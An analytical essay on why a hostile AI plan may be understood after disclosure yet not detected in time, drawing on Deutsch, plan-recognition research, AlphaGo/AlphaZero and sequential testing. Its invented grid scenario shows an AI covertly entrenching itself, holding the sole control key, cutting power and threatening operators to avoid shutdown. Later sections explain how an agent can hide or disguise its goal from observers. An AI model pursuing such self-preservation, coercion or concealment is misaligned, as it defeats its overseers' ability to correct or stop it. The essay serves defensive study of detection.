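# Detecting a hostile AI plan in time versus understanding it once revealed

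## How does understanding a plan differ from detecting it in time?

A superintelligent AI is one that thinks far better than humans do on practically every subject. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether such an AI could defeat humanity if it turned hostile, partly because they disagree about whether humans could understand its plan. Some fear a plan that humans could not grasp. Others answer that humans can grasp anything once it is explained to them, so no such plan could exist. They may well be right, but that would not settle the practical question of whether anyone would realise a plan was under way in time to stop it.

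The optimists draw mostly on the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls humans "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces his response to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch sees two ways to read this. If human brains lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the shortfall, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. The other reading is that brains lack something no machine could supply, which would mean that part of the world can't be explained. Deutsch thinks anyone who believes that might as well believe in the supernatural.

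This rests on a result about computers that any machine with a certain basic set of operations can carry out every computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch takes thinking to be a form of computation, and so concludes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that humans can think whatever an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with the full range of human thought) can think, apart from differences in speed and memory that technology can level out. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, a blog post by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2022), quotes the book's conclusion that there can be "no such thing as a superhuman mind as such", and that no artificial scientist will ever use concepts that humans are inherently unable to understand.

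The same commenter quotes Elliot Temple, a writer who draws on Deutsch and the philosopher Karl Popper. Temple argues that human minds are universal and that an AGI will at best be universal too, so "It won't dramatically outthink us." If that is right, no AI could beat humanity with a plan beyond human understanding, and there is less to fear from AI.

Deutsch holds that any mind's thoughts must be within human reach, but he claims only that humans can make things go well "if we play our cards right". When the writer Sam Harris asked him in *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016) whether some deep principle of computation or knowledge prevents people from building a catastrophic AI, he said no. Many people who share his philosophy seem to agree. *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk* is an essay by a critic who had argued with "critical rationalists", followers of Popper and Deutsch. Most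 of those the critic talked to apparently accepted that AIs much more productive than humans could wipe out humanity if they had the motive, but doubted that they would have it. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, whose author credits Deutsch with ending a decade of worry, also bases its confidence on the character of a true AGI, which it describes as a person and a potential collaborator. The question of detection only arises if that hope fails and the AI is hostile.

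Written out in full, the inference about plans needs a premise that its supporters tend to leave unspoken:

1. Humans can understand any plan that an AI could form.
2. Whatever humans could understand, they would notice in time.
3. So no AI can defeat humans by a plan that takes them unawares.

Deutsch's theory supports premise 1. Nothing in it supports premise 2, and some of his own examples count against it. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that the writer Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because Hall won't do the work of learning it, although nothing about his brain prevents it. Someone like Hall could sit next to two Mandarin speakers arranging to rob him and have no idea there was a plot, even though he has every capacity he needs to understand it. Universality, as Deutsch means it, also doesn't guarantee that a person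 can solve a problem by a given time. In the same interview he allows that there are route-planning problems no human could finish within the age of the universe.

Häggström writes that if being a universal explainer protected humanity from an army of robots, it would equally protect him from losing to Magnus Carlsen at chess. The commenter protested that Deutsch never argued any such thing. That is fair to Deutsch, but the example still counts against inferring safety from the ability to understand. Carlsen could explain every move after the game, and Häggström would presumably follow, but he would still have lost. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* objects to this kind of reasoning because the world "isn't a giant chess game". The objection deserves weight as a warning about how much intelligence alone can achieve outside a game. But the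 same difference can make a hostile plan harder to detect. A chess player knows that there is an opponent who wants to win, and sees every move. Somebody watching an AI at work may have none of these advantages.

### Three tasks and one plan

*Understanding after disclosure* means grasping how a plan works once someone has explained it or it has succeeded. *Recognition in time* means concluding from the steps taken so far that a hostile plan is under way, while a response could still stop it. This requires somebody to think of the plan from its early steps and somebody to become sure enough of it to act. The first can happen without the second.

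An invented case shows how far apart they can lie. Suppose that an AI system handles maintenance and purchasing for a regional electricity grid, and that, unknown to anyone, it aims to make itself impossible to switch off. Nothing in its plan is especially clever:

1. It reports, correctly, that the control units in the substations are wearing out.
2. It runs a tender for new units and picks the cheapest that meet the specification.
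3. It draws up a two-year schedule for installing them.
4. It proposes an end to the drills in which staff practise switching the grid by hand. The drills cost overtime and now and then cause a blackout.
5. It takes over writing the units' software after the contractor delivers two faulty versions.
6. It stores copies of itself at a second data centre, in line with the utility's rules on backups.
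7. It submits a security update for approval. Under the update, the units will obey only commands signed with a digital key that the system alone holds.
8. The update goes live overnight.
9. The system cuts the power to one district for an hour and confirms that the operators cannot restore it.
10. It informs the utility that the lights will stay on for as long as nobody tries to shut it down.

Step 7 is the *last useful moment*, the latest point when someone who recognized the plan could still stop it. Until then an engineer can refuse the update. Once the update is live, the engineers lack both the key and practice at working by hand.

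After step 3, an observer at the utility knows that old equipment needs replacing, what the new equipment costs and when it will arrive. A utility with an honest AI, or with no AI, would have produced the same paperwork. She has probably not thought of the hostile explanation, and if she had, she would have no evidence for it. Yet if someone gave her the complete list of steps, she would understand the plan in a couple of minutes.

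After step 7, some evidence of the plan is visible. The system writes the software and keeps copies of itself elsewhere, the staff no longer practise, and the system is now seeking sole control of the key. A wary engineer might connect these facts and guess the plan just in time, but being sure enough to act is harder. Signed commands are good security practice, so to hold the update back she must persuade a manager to leave the grid exposed because of a pattern that a competent modernisation programme would also produce. If she is wrong, she has raised a false alarm, a warning when no hostile plan exists, and people will take her next warning less seriously.

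She also does not know that this is step 7, and nothing about the update shows that this is the last moment when acting would help. To recognize that, she would need to know what steps 8 to 10 will be, and those are part of the plan she is trying to discover. Without that knowledge, waiting another week for better evidence will seem prudent to her.

After step 10, any engineer in the building could explain what the drills had been good for and why removing them served the system's plan. As Deutsch would predict, the engineers understand the plan completely, but they do so three steps late.

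Deutsch's account of how people interpret one another's actions partly explains the delay. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he describes early humans learning to light a fire by watching someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. The learner has to guess what the other person is trying to achieve and how each action contributes, and most guesses are wrong at first. He adds that weighing the evidence between existing guesses is not enough, because someone must first come up with the right one, and that takes creativity. (Computer scientists study a formal version of this problem called plan recognition, which means inferring an agent's goal and plan from part of its behavior.) The learner's task is easier than that of the engineer at the utility, because the learner eventually sees the fire lit, can watch again the next day, and has a teacher with no reason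 to mislead. The engineer sees the plan carried out only once and has to guess right before it is complete, and the AI may have chosen each step because it invites the wrong guess.

A fast planner leaves even less time to correct wrong guesses. Harris asked Deutsch to imagine AIs that think a million times faster than people, so that one week of theirs holds about 20,000 years of human thought. Deutsch answered that the AIs would do one year of thinking before they did 20,000, and at that point they would like to take humans along. Their ideas would not yet have moved far from ours, so people could adopt the better ones and argue the AIs out of the rest. He also expected people to have brain add-ons built from the same technology. His answer seems reasonable for AIs that share their thoughts as they go, though he was assuming AIs that start out well disposed. Harris then asked what would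 happen if humans discovered that an AI's goals differed from theirs only once they could no longer control it. Deutsch found that timing implausible but, granting it for the sake of argument, compared the result to the alien values that human descendants might hold in 20,000 years. This comparison addresses how bad the divergence would be, but not how anyone would discover it sooner. Observers might narrow the gap in speed by setting other AI systems to watch.

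### Plans that nobody would expect to work

Many people who fear superintelligence have something stranger in mind than the grid plan. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it *cognitive uncontainability*, a term explained in an entry of that name on Arbital, a reference site he helped to write. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when humans cannot imagine all of its options and so cannot foresee what it will do. Usually this is because the agent is more skilled than they are. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well by making those moves. But a system that is less capable than humans overall can also surprise them if it searches among possibilities they seldom consider. Uncontainability also depends heavily on how many options the domain allows. A perfect player of tic-tac-toe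 can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, unless it goes outside the game and, in Arbital's example, pays a bystander to punch the human. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats the term as a synonym for the unpredictability of AI.

*Strong cognitive uncontainability* is more demanding. An agent has it when some of its strategies are ones an observer would not expect to work even if told about them in advance, because the observer lacks background facts. In Yudkowsky's example, someone in the 11th century who is asked how to cool a house might sensibly suggest running river water over nearby surfaces. He would not recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because he does not know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. He could reject the exact design even if he came across it himself.

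This is compatible with Deutsch's claim. The 11th-century householder lacks facts, and if someone taught him those facts, he would understand the machine as well as its owners do. Deutsch rules out the more radical possibility that an AI might use powers nobody could explain to humans even after the event, just as nobody can explain the air conditioner to a chimpanzee. Some commenters under the forum post on universal explainers do not think he has ruled it out. One argues that human memory is finite and that a large enough shortfall in quantity becomes a difference in kind. Another says that with an endless notebook and endless time he could probably work through an enormous calculation step by step and still not understand the result.

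The argument about detection does not require settling that dispute, because it holds even if the plan is fully intelligible. The grid plan involves no unknown physics and no missing facts. It is not a case of strong uncontainability, since any engineer who read the list beforehand would expect it to work. It need not even be a case of the ordinary kind, because a security consultant might have described this very scenario years earlier in a report on possible threats to the grid. She would still have to find out that it was happening, at this utility and this year, while the other scenarios in her report were not. Uncontainability of either sort would make her job harder, because nobody can watch for something they cannot imagine, but the job is hard even without it. Someone who regards all talk of incomprehensible minds as superstition can therefore still accept the argument about detection.

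### What "innocuous-looking" can mean

Much now depends on the claim that the steps of a hostile plan would look harmless, and people can mean quite different things by that.

They may mean that each step is legitimate in itself, as steps 1 to 3 of the grid plan are. An honest system would and should take them too. An inspector who passes the tender has made no mistake, and a stricter inspector would also pass it, so checking the steps one at a time will not help.

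Or they may mean that each step has an innocent explanation that is more likely than a hostile one, even if the step itself is irregular. Suppose that at step 6 the system copied itself to the second data centre without a required signature. The observer notices the irregularity but attributes it to sloppiness, and she is right to, because sloppiness is common and plots against the grid are rare. This is weaker cover than full legitimacy, because a plot can become more likely as irregularities accumulate.

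"Innocuous-looking" may instead mean only that nobody connects the steps. The purchasing department saw the tender, the training office agreed to drop the drills, the software team received the update, and the data centre manager approved the backups. Each of them may even have been slightly puzzled. In this case, the steps look innocuous more because of how the utility divides its work than because of the plan itself, and the utility could address that by having one person review the records together.

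Whether each step is legitimate, whether the steps look suspicious together, and whether anyone notices them are separate questions. Ten legitimate steps can look very odd together, and a flagrant step can go unnoticed because the one person who would have understood it works in another building. So the statement that every step looked innocent does not alone show that recognition would have failed. We would still need to know what that person could have worked out by step 7 if she had had all the records.

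## Why is a hidden plan harder to recognize than a revealed plan is to check?

Even if one engineer at the utility had all the records, she would find it far easier to check the finished list of ten steps than to work out what the first seven are for. Computer scientists have studied formal versions of both tasks, and their results show fairly precisely where the extra difficulty comes from and where it is easy to exaggerate.

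### Checking a plan and finding one

Much of this work uses STRIPS, a planning language from 1971. It describes the world as a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can take effect. The action then makes some facts true and others false. At the utility, the action "install the security update" might have the precondition "the engineers have approved the update" and make it true that "the units obey only signed commands". A plan is a sequence of actions, and it succeeds if the goal holds at the end.

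Someone checking a written plan works through it one action at a time and never has to consider actions outside it. She starts with a list of the current facts and confirms that the first action's preconditions hold. She then removes the facts that the action makes false, adds those it makes true, and repeats the process for the next action. A plan with ten actions takes ten rounds, after which she checks whether the goal is among the facts.

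Finding out whether any plan would reach a goal is much harder. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that this problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all the others. Computer scientists usually assume that no such method exists, although Bylander notes that nobody had proved it. Planning is hard because a planner may have to consider so many situations. Thirty facts, each true or false, allow more than a billion states of the world, and the shortest route to a goal can pass through an enormous number of them. The problem stays PSPACE-complete even if no action has more than two preconditions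 and two effects.

Recognizing a hidden plan may still be feasible in practice, because the theorem concerns the hardest possible cases, and real ones may be easy. Bylander mentions other work of his in which an efficient method solves most planning problems, given certain assumptions about which problems turn up. He also identifies families of problems that are always easy. One is a version of the toy problem of rearranging stacks of blocks, which can always be solved by putting every block on the table and then building the new stacks from the bottom. An engineer who knows power systems doesn't search through every state of the world either. Checking is also quick only if the plan is reasonably short, since a plan with a billion steps takes a billion rounds to check.

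The theorem doesn't favour the plotter over the watcher, because an AI that wants to take over the utility must find its plan among the same billions of possibilities. The AI's advantage is that it starts from one goal and needs only one plan that reaches it. The watcher starts from a handful of actions and must solve a separate planning problem for every goal the AI might have, to work out whether those actions would make sense as part of a plan for it.

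### Working back from actions to goals

Henry Kautz and James Allen published the classic formulation of plan recognition in 1986. Their observer has a library of plans and the steps that belong to each, and looks for the smallest set of plans that accounts for everything the agent has done. If somebody boils water and takes out a teabag, "making tea" explains both actions, so the observer doesn't need to suppose that he is boiling an egg and also tidying the cupboard. At the utility, "modernise the control units" would be enough to explain the early steps. The observer would also have to consider a takeover if the library contained a takeover plan that begins the same way, but would otherwise conclude that the agent is modernising the units.

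Kautz and Allen's observer assumes that the library is complete. According to *Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy* (1990), a thesis that tried to drop this assumption, most systems at the time relied on a full set of stored plans and failed on new ones.

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, found a way to do without the library. Their observer needs a description of what each possible action does and a list of goals that the agent might have. Ordinary planning software then works out the plans. For each goal G on the list, it calculates two costs:

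- c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that includes the observed actions O in the order they occurred
- c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not

The difference between them, Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O), measures how far out of its way an agent with that goal would have gone by acting as it did. Ramírez and Geffner turn this into odds:

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−βΔ)

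The left side is the odds that an agent with goal G does what the observer saw. The positive number β is how strongly the agent prefers plans with a lower cost. If Δ is zero, the agent could equally well have acted otherwise, and the odds are even. If Δ is large, the observed actions would be a large detour on the way to G, so G explains them poorly. If Δ is negative, avoiding the actions would have raised the plan's cost, so the observer should expect them from an agent with that goal. To get the probability of each goal, the observer multiplies the probability of the actions given that goal by the goal's prior probability, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

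In a simple example, a robot starts on tile (0,0) of a floor of square tiles and moves one tile at a time, right, left, up or down, at a cost of 1 per move. The observer believes it is equally likely to be heading for either of two doors, at (4,3) and (4,−3). Each door is seven moves away, four to the right and three up or down. The robot moves right four times, to (4,0). For either door, the shortest route that includes those four moves is seven moves long, and so is the shortest route that does not. Δ is therefore zero for both doors, and the observer still considers them equally likely after more than half the journey.

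The robot's fifth move takes it up to (4,1). Δ is still zero for the upper door. To reach the lower door, the robot would now have to come back down, for a total of nine moves, so Δ for that door is 2. With β set at 1, the observer's probability for the upper door rises from 50% to about 81%. One more move up raises it to 97%.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem. In one that bears directly on hostile plans, a simulated hacker probes and attacks a set of servers, and the observer has a list of 15 possible goals on average. When the observer saw only a tenth of the hacker's actions, the method always ranked the true goal first or tied for first, and on average fewer than two goals held first place. When the observer saw half the actions, the method always ranked the true goal first with no ties. These results are evidence that early recognition can work.

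But the observer in that test had a good deal of help. The visible actions were a sample from the hacker's plan and could include late ones, whereas somebody watching a plan unfold sees only the beginning. More importantly, every goal on the list was an attack or a combination of attacks, so the observer knew she was watching a hacker and only had to work out what the hacker was after. The engineer at the utility would first have to work out whether there is a hostile plan at all.

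### Goals that are not on the list

Suppose the robot's goal is to leave a package on tile (4,0), which a robot bound for either door might well cross. Once it has done so, the observer's calculation still gives each door 50%. The method divides 100% among the listed goals, so an unlisted goal gets nothing, however well it fits. If the robot then rolls on through the upper door, the observer will be right about where it was going and almost certain that she understood it, but she will have missed that its goal was to leave the package.

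The planning software can't calculate the most efficient way to reach an unspecified goal, so adding "something else" to the list of goals wouldn't work. A better precaution is to watch for behavior that fits every listed goal badly. This would expose a plotter whose actions make no sense for any honest purpose, but not the robot with the package, which always follows a shortest route to the door.

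A goal may be missing from the observer's list because she lacks the facts to imagine it, as with strong cognitive uncontainability, but more often there are too many goals to list. An AI can pursue hidden aims alongside its official job. If it might have any of 20 side aims, they can combine in more than a million ways, and Ramírez and Geffner's method needs two runs of the planning software for each combination. The observer has to exclude most combinations before she knows what she is looking for.

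An observer who lists the true goal among the candidates may still not rank it first. Ramírez and Geffner point out that the true goal sometimes scores lower than another one even though the agent is pursuing it efficiently. This happens when the agent could have reached its true goal just as efficiently in other ways, while the rival goal required the actions that the observer saw. They rightly call this "entirely reasonable". For example, anyone who wants to replace worn-out control units has to buy new ones, whereas an AI that wants to seize the electricity grid could probably do it in several ways, so an order for new units is mild evidence of honesty. An AI with many routes to its goal can keep choosing steps that an honest system would have had to take anyway.

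### How long an agent can keep its goal hidden

So far the observer has had to take the robot's surroundings as given. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, asked instead how a designer could arrange the surroundings so that agents reveal their goals sooner. They introduced a measure called worst-case distinctiveness, which is the largest number of steps an agent can take along an optimal route to one goal while still being on an optimal route to a different goal. Despite the name, a high number is bad for the observer.

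On the tiled floor, a robot that never wastes a move can hide which door it is heading for during at most four moves. It can move right four times on its way to either door, but any move up or down rules one of them out. There are 35 shortest routes to the upper door. Fifteen begin with a move up and reveal the goal at once, and only one hides it for all four moves. A robot that chose among the 35 at random would seldom take that route, but a robot trying to hide its goal could take it every time and arrive no later.

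Now put a pillar on tile (2,0). The robot can still move right once, to (1,0), but then it has to turn up or down. Both doors are still seven moves away, yet worst-case distinctiveness has dropped from four to one. If closing a door takes as long as three of the robot's moves, the pillar decides whether the observer can act in time. On the open floor, she may not learn which door to close until the fifth move, when only two are left. With the pillar in place she knows by the second move, with five to go. She is no cleverer than before and the robot is no clumsier. (A pillar on (1,0) would be better still, because the very first move would give the goal away.)

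Keren and colleagues give the example of an airport where security staff want to know early whether a passenger is walking towards the domestic or the international gates. In their simplified floor plan, a passenger can take four steps before their destination becomes clear. A single well-placed barrier reduces this to zero without lengthening the walk to either gate.

The utility could similarly require that at least two named people always hold a working copy of any key that controls the substations. An honest modernisation programme could follow that rule, but to carry out its takeover the AI would have to ask for an exception, break the rule or change its plan. The managers could adopt the rule without having imagined this particular plot, because most ways of shutting people out of the grid would conflict with it. The rule therefore partly makes up for the gaps in any list of goals.

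How much a designer can gain varies. Keren and colleagues tried to reduce worst-case distinctiveness in several hundred test problems by forbidding certain actions without making any goal harder to reach. With the better of their two search methods, they reduced it in 47% of the problems in one domain but only 9% in another. A designer who accepts some cost has more options. The utility, for instance, could have kept paying for the drills. The approach works only where the designer controls what the agent can do.

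Keren and colleagues also assume that the observer sees every action and that the agent always takes an optimal route. Later work relaxed both assumptions. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* deals with steps the observer can't see and proposes placing sensors where they would reveal most. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* extends the measure to agents that take inefficient routes, whether on purpose or not.

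Deliberate inefficiency can mislead an observer as well as delay recognition. If the robot on the open floor can spare two moves, it can step down from (4,0) to (4,−1) before turning back towards the upper door. After that fifth move, an observer using Ramírez and Geffner's method with β at 1 would give the lower door a probability of 81%, and she might send someone to close it.

### When every move is visible

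An observer can fail to recognize a plan even when she sees everything and knows exactly what the other side wants. Board games meet both conditions, and expert observers still have trouble following the play.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built at Google's DeepMind, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and both can see the whole board. On its 37th move in the second game, AlphaGo left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and played elsewhere, just beneath a single white stone. Metz (2016), in *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google’s AI Play Go*, wrote that the move did not seem to connect with what had come before and that the commentators could not begin to judge its merits (the latter quoted in Snell, 2016, *The sadness and beauty of a computer that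 plays Go*). One commentator double-checked his screens in case there had been a mistake, according to Google Arts & Culture. Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply.

AlphaGo won the game, and the move that had looked like an error came to be seen as the critical one. Gigaom puts the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000. Future of Life Institute's *The human dethroning continues* quotes Lee as saying afterwards that at no point had he felt he was leading. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) describes the same uncertainty in the fifth game, when an early move looked like a mistake but might have been a creative new idea, and commentators went back and forth until very late about who was ahead.

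The commentators knew that AlphaGo was playing to win, and it was not trying to deceive them. They still couldn't see how that one stone served the goal, because its value depended on later moves. This is only an anecdote, and people remember the move because it was exceptional. The commentators presumably understood most of AlphaGo's other moves. Fan Hui, the European champion, was also puzzled, but within about ten seconds he saw how the stone fitted in with the ones already on the board. He had lost five games to AlphaGo the previous autumn and had been advising its developers since. Long experience with a particular system may therefore shorten the delay a good deal.

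Chess offers more systematic evidence about what experts can learn from such moves after seeing them. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned to play chess at a superhuman level without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's internal calculations for ideas that human players do not use, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

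Researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. To keep only patterns that could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each one and checked whether it improved on new examples. This test eliminated 97.6% of the patterns. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because those patterns did not seem to distinguish AlphaZero's games clearly enough from human games.

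Each grandmaster in the study first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. He then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles that drew on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
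| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four did better afterwards. Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one of the puzzles, a crucial move looks unimportant. The grandmaster moved his bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn one square to drive it away. In the line AlphaZero calculated, the bishop then retreats to e3, where the grandmaster had put it, and the only difference is that the black pawn is one square further forward. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, the most valuable piece apart from the king. This leaves White with the better position, but White would be losing if the pawn had not moved. A spectator who saw the bishop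 go to g5 and then retreat would have little reason to suspect that White was preparing a queen sacrifice.

These results support Deutsch's view of understanding after disclosure. Just by looking at a few examples, the players learned something from ideas they had described as "not natural". How much they learned is less certain, because with only four players and a few puzzles per concept, differences in puzzle difficulty could account for some of the gain. Schut and colleagues add that the first two phases may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves, and they call the work a proof of concept. The players also saw only ideas that had passed a severe test of teachability, so the study can't show that people could learn all of AlphaZero's concepts.

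In the last phase, the players had to apply what they had learned to positions they had never seen, and they succeeded more often than before. Explaining old plans may therefore help people spot new ones of the same kind. But even just after their lesson, the players missed 27 of the 51 new puzzles. An earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), includes cases in which a grandmaster mentioned the correct move, AlphaZero's, but chose another. The engineer at the utility could likewise think of the takeover but decide that another explanation was better.

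Someone solving a puzzle also knows that there is something to find, whereas the engineer doesn't know this. The grandmasters could spend a long time on each position because they knew that it contained a good idea. Nobody asked them to watch AlphaZero play and say what it was preparing. To test that, researchers could mix the beginnings of AlphaZero's plans with stretches of ordinary play and stop each one after a few moves, while the other side could still prevent any plan. They could then ask the grandmasters whether a plan was under way.

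## How much evidence do many small steps give?

An engineer who has thought of the hostile explanation still has to decide whether it is true. At the utility, she has only a series of small clues, each of which an honest AI could also have produced. Weak clues can add up to near certainty, and statisticians have known since the 1940s how to combine them efficiently. She can also use their method to estimate roughly how many clues she will need, but the plan may be over before she has that many.

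### Adding up weak clues

An observation's *likelihood ratio* is its probability if a hostile plan exists divided by its probability if none does. Suppose that in any given year 20% of AI systems plotting to seize a power grid would propose an end to manual drills, and that 10% of honest systems would too, because drills are expensive. The proposal then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds of a plot, whatever those odds were before. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

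If the clues are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten clues with a ratio of 2 each multiply the odds by 1,024, and twenty multiply them by about a million. If one system in 100,000 is plotting, ten such clues raise the probability of a plot from 0.001% to about 1%, and twenty raise it to about 91%. So it is a mistake to dismiss a suspicion just because each clue behind it is weak.

During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for when to stop collecting evidence and decide. His sequential test uses the natural logarithm of each ratio, so that the observer can add instead of multiplying. Clues that favour a plot raise her running total, and clues that favour honesty lower it. If the total passes an upper threshold, she concludes that there is a plot. If it drops below a lower threshold, she concludes that there isn't. Otherwise she waits for the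 next observation. Lauritzen (2004), in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, gives close approximations for both thresholds:

upper threshold = ln((1 − β) / α)

lower threshold = ln(β / (1 − α))

Here α is the probability of a false alarm about an honest system, and β is the probability of clearing a system that is plotting. An engineer who accepts one false alarm per 10,000 honest systems and a 1% chance of missing a plot gets an upper threshold of 9.2 and a lower threshold of −4.6.

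No other test with error rates this low needs fewer observations on average, as Lauritzen notes. A cleverer analyst with the same observations could not expect to be equally sure any sooner. (This assumes that the observer knows how probable each observation is with and without a plot, which is more than the engineer knows.) The length of the wait is then roughly

expected number of steps ≈ threshold / average information per step

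where the information per step is the average amount that one step adds to the total when there really is a plot.

Suppose that every week the engineer scores how much control has passed from the staff to the AI. Under an honest modernisation programme, the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Under a plot, they have the same variance but a slightly higher average, δ. A score of x adds δx − δ²/2 to the total, so if there is a plot, the total grows by an average of δ²/2 a week.

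With a shift of 0.5, the total grows by an average of 0.125 a week and takes about 74 weeks to reach 9.2. With a shift of 0.1, it grows by only 0.005 a week and takes about 1,840 weeks, or 35 years. If the last useful moment comes at the end of the two-year installation, the engineer would on average detect the first plot seven months before it and the second decades after it.

Even the larger shift is hard to see in any one week, because 31% of honest weeks score above the plot's average. The wait also varies, and about one in six plots with a shift of 0.5 would still be undetected after two years. Cutting the shift to a fifth makes the wait 25 times as long, because the information per step is proportional to the square of the shift. Researchers in AI control, who study how to use AI systems safely even if the systems are hostile, have found that sabotage spread over many actions is harder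 to catch than a single act.

Scoring more often helps only if each score adds new information. Thirty daily readings of something that changes once a month give about as much evidence as one reading.

The engineer must also choose in advance what size of shift to test for. If she tests for 0.5 and the true shift is 0.1, the total falls by an average of 0.075 a week, and the test will clear the AI more than 99 times in 100. She could test for 0.1, but then a plot with a shift of 0.5 would take about 204 weeks to detect, nearly three times as long as with a test for 0.5.

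The grid plan has ten steps, and the last useful moment comes at step 7. An honest system would also have taken steps 1 to 3, so those have a ratio of 1 and add nothing. For the evidence to reach a ratio of 10,000 in time, the next four steps (the end of the drills, the takeover of the software, the backup copies and the signed commands) would need ratios averaging 10. Competent modernisers do all of these things, so a ratio of 2 for each seems more realistic, which gives a combined ratio of 16. Even an engineer who weighed every step perfectly would not have enough evidence by the time the update went live.

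### Whose steps are they?

The total is meaningful only if the steps belong to one actor or one plan. Suppose that steps 4 to 7 did have a ratio of 10 each. Someone with all the records would reach 10,000 just in time. But the training office knows only about the drills and the data centre manager knows only about the backups, so each has a ratio of 10. The software team has seen the other two steps and has a ratio of 100. None of them is close to the threshold, although their combined evidence would reach it.

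Adding up every record can also hide a plot. If half of the weekly scores come from unrelated honest projects, they lower the total by as much, on average, as the plot raises it, so the total fluctuates around zero however long the engineer waits. The unrelated scores are noise, a term that scholars of military surprise also use for the many misleading reports that obscure a real warning. To exclude the unrelated scores, the engineer has to know which steps belong together, which is part of what she is trying to find out. If many copies of one AI model work at the utility, she also has to decide whether to treat them as one actor.

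Adding up only the steps that look suspicious would be worse, because any large organisation produces enough odd events to fill such a list. Her clues may also not be independent. If a single budget cut led the utility both to end the drills and to let the AI write the software, she has one clue, not two, and multiplying the ratios would exaggerate the evidence.

### Rare plots and frequent alarms

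A detector that rarely flags honest AI systems can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose 100 of ten million AI systems are hostile, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. A detector that catches 99% of the hostile systems and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones will flag 99 hostile systems and about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. At the same false-alarm rate, a scan of 481 million transcripts, the number Anthropic scanned, would produce about 481,000 false alarms.

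Such an alarm is still valuable because it raises the probability of a plot about a thousandfold. If a second, independent check of the same quality also raised an alarm, the probability would rise to about 91%. But the second check takes time, and it is independent only if an honest system that sets off the first detector is no more likely than other honest systems to set off the second.

Computer security has the same problem. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a small site whose machines log a million records a day, about 20 of them from two real break-ins. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 innocent record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would still be false. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, the share of alarms that were real would fall from 66% to 58%. If it instead caught every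 intrusion but raised a false alarm on 1 innocent record in 1,000, that share would fall to about 2%. Preventing false alarms therefore matters much more here than catching the last few intruders. Axelsson also cites research suggesting that most operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false.

His imaginary site had one security officer, who also had other duties. AI models can now follow up far more alarms than one person could, so false alarms are less of a burden than they were in 2000. But following up alarms doesn't change the share that are real, and a manager who halts a grid project because of a false alarm still does just as much harm.

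The base rate also affects how long the engineer at the utility should wait. At a total of 9.2 she has the false-alarm rate she asked for. But if only one system in 100,000 is plotting, just 9% of her alarms will be real. To be surer than that, she needs a higher total:

| What the engineer wants | Total needed | Weeks at a shift of 0.5 | Weeks at a shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false alarm in 10,000 honest systems | 9.2 | 74 | 1,840 |
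| An even chance that the plot is real | 11.5 | 92 | 2,300 |
| A 99% chance that the plot is real | 16.1 | 129 | 3,220 |

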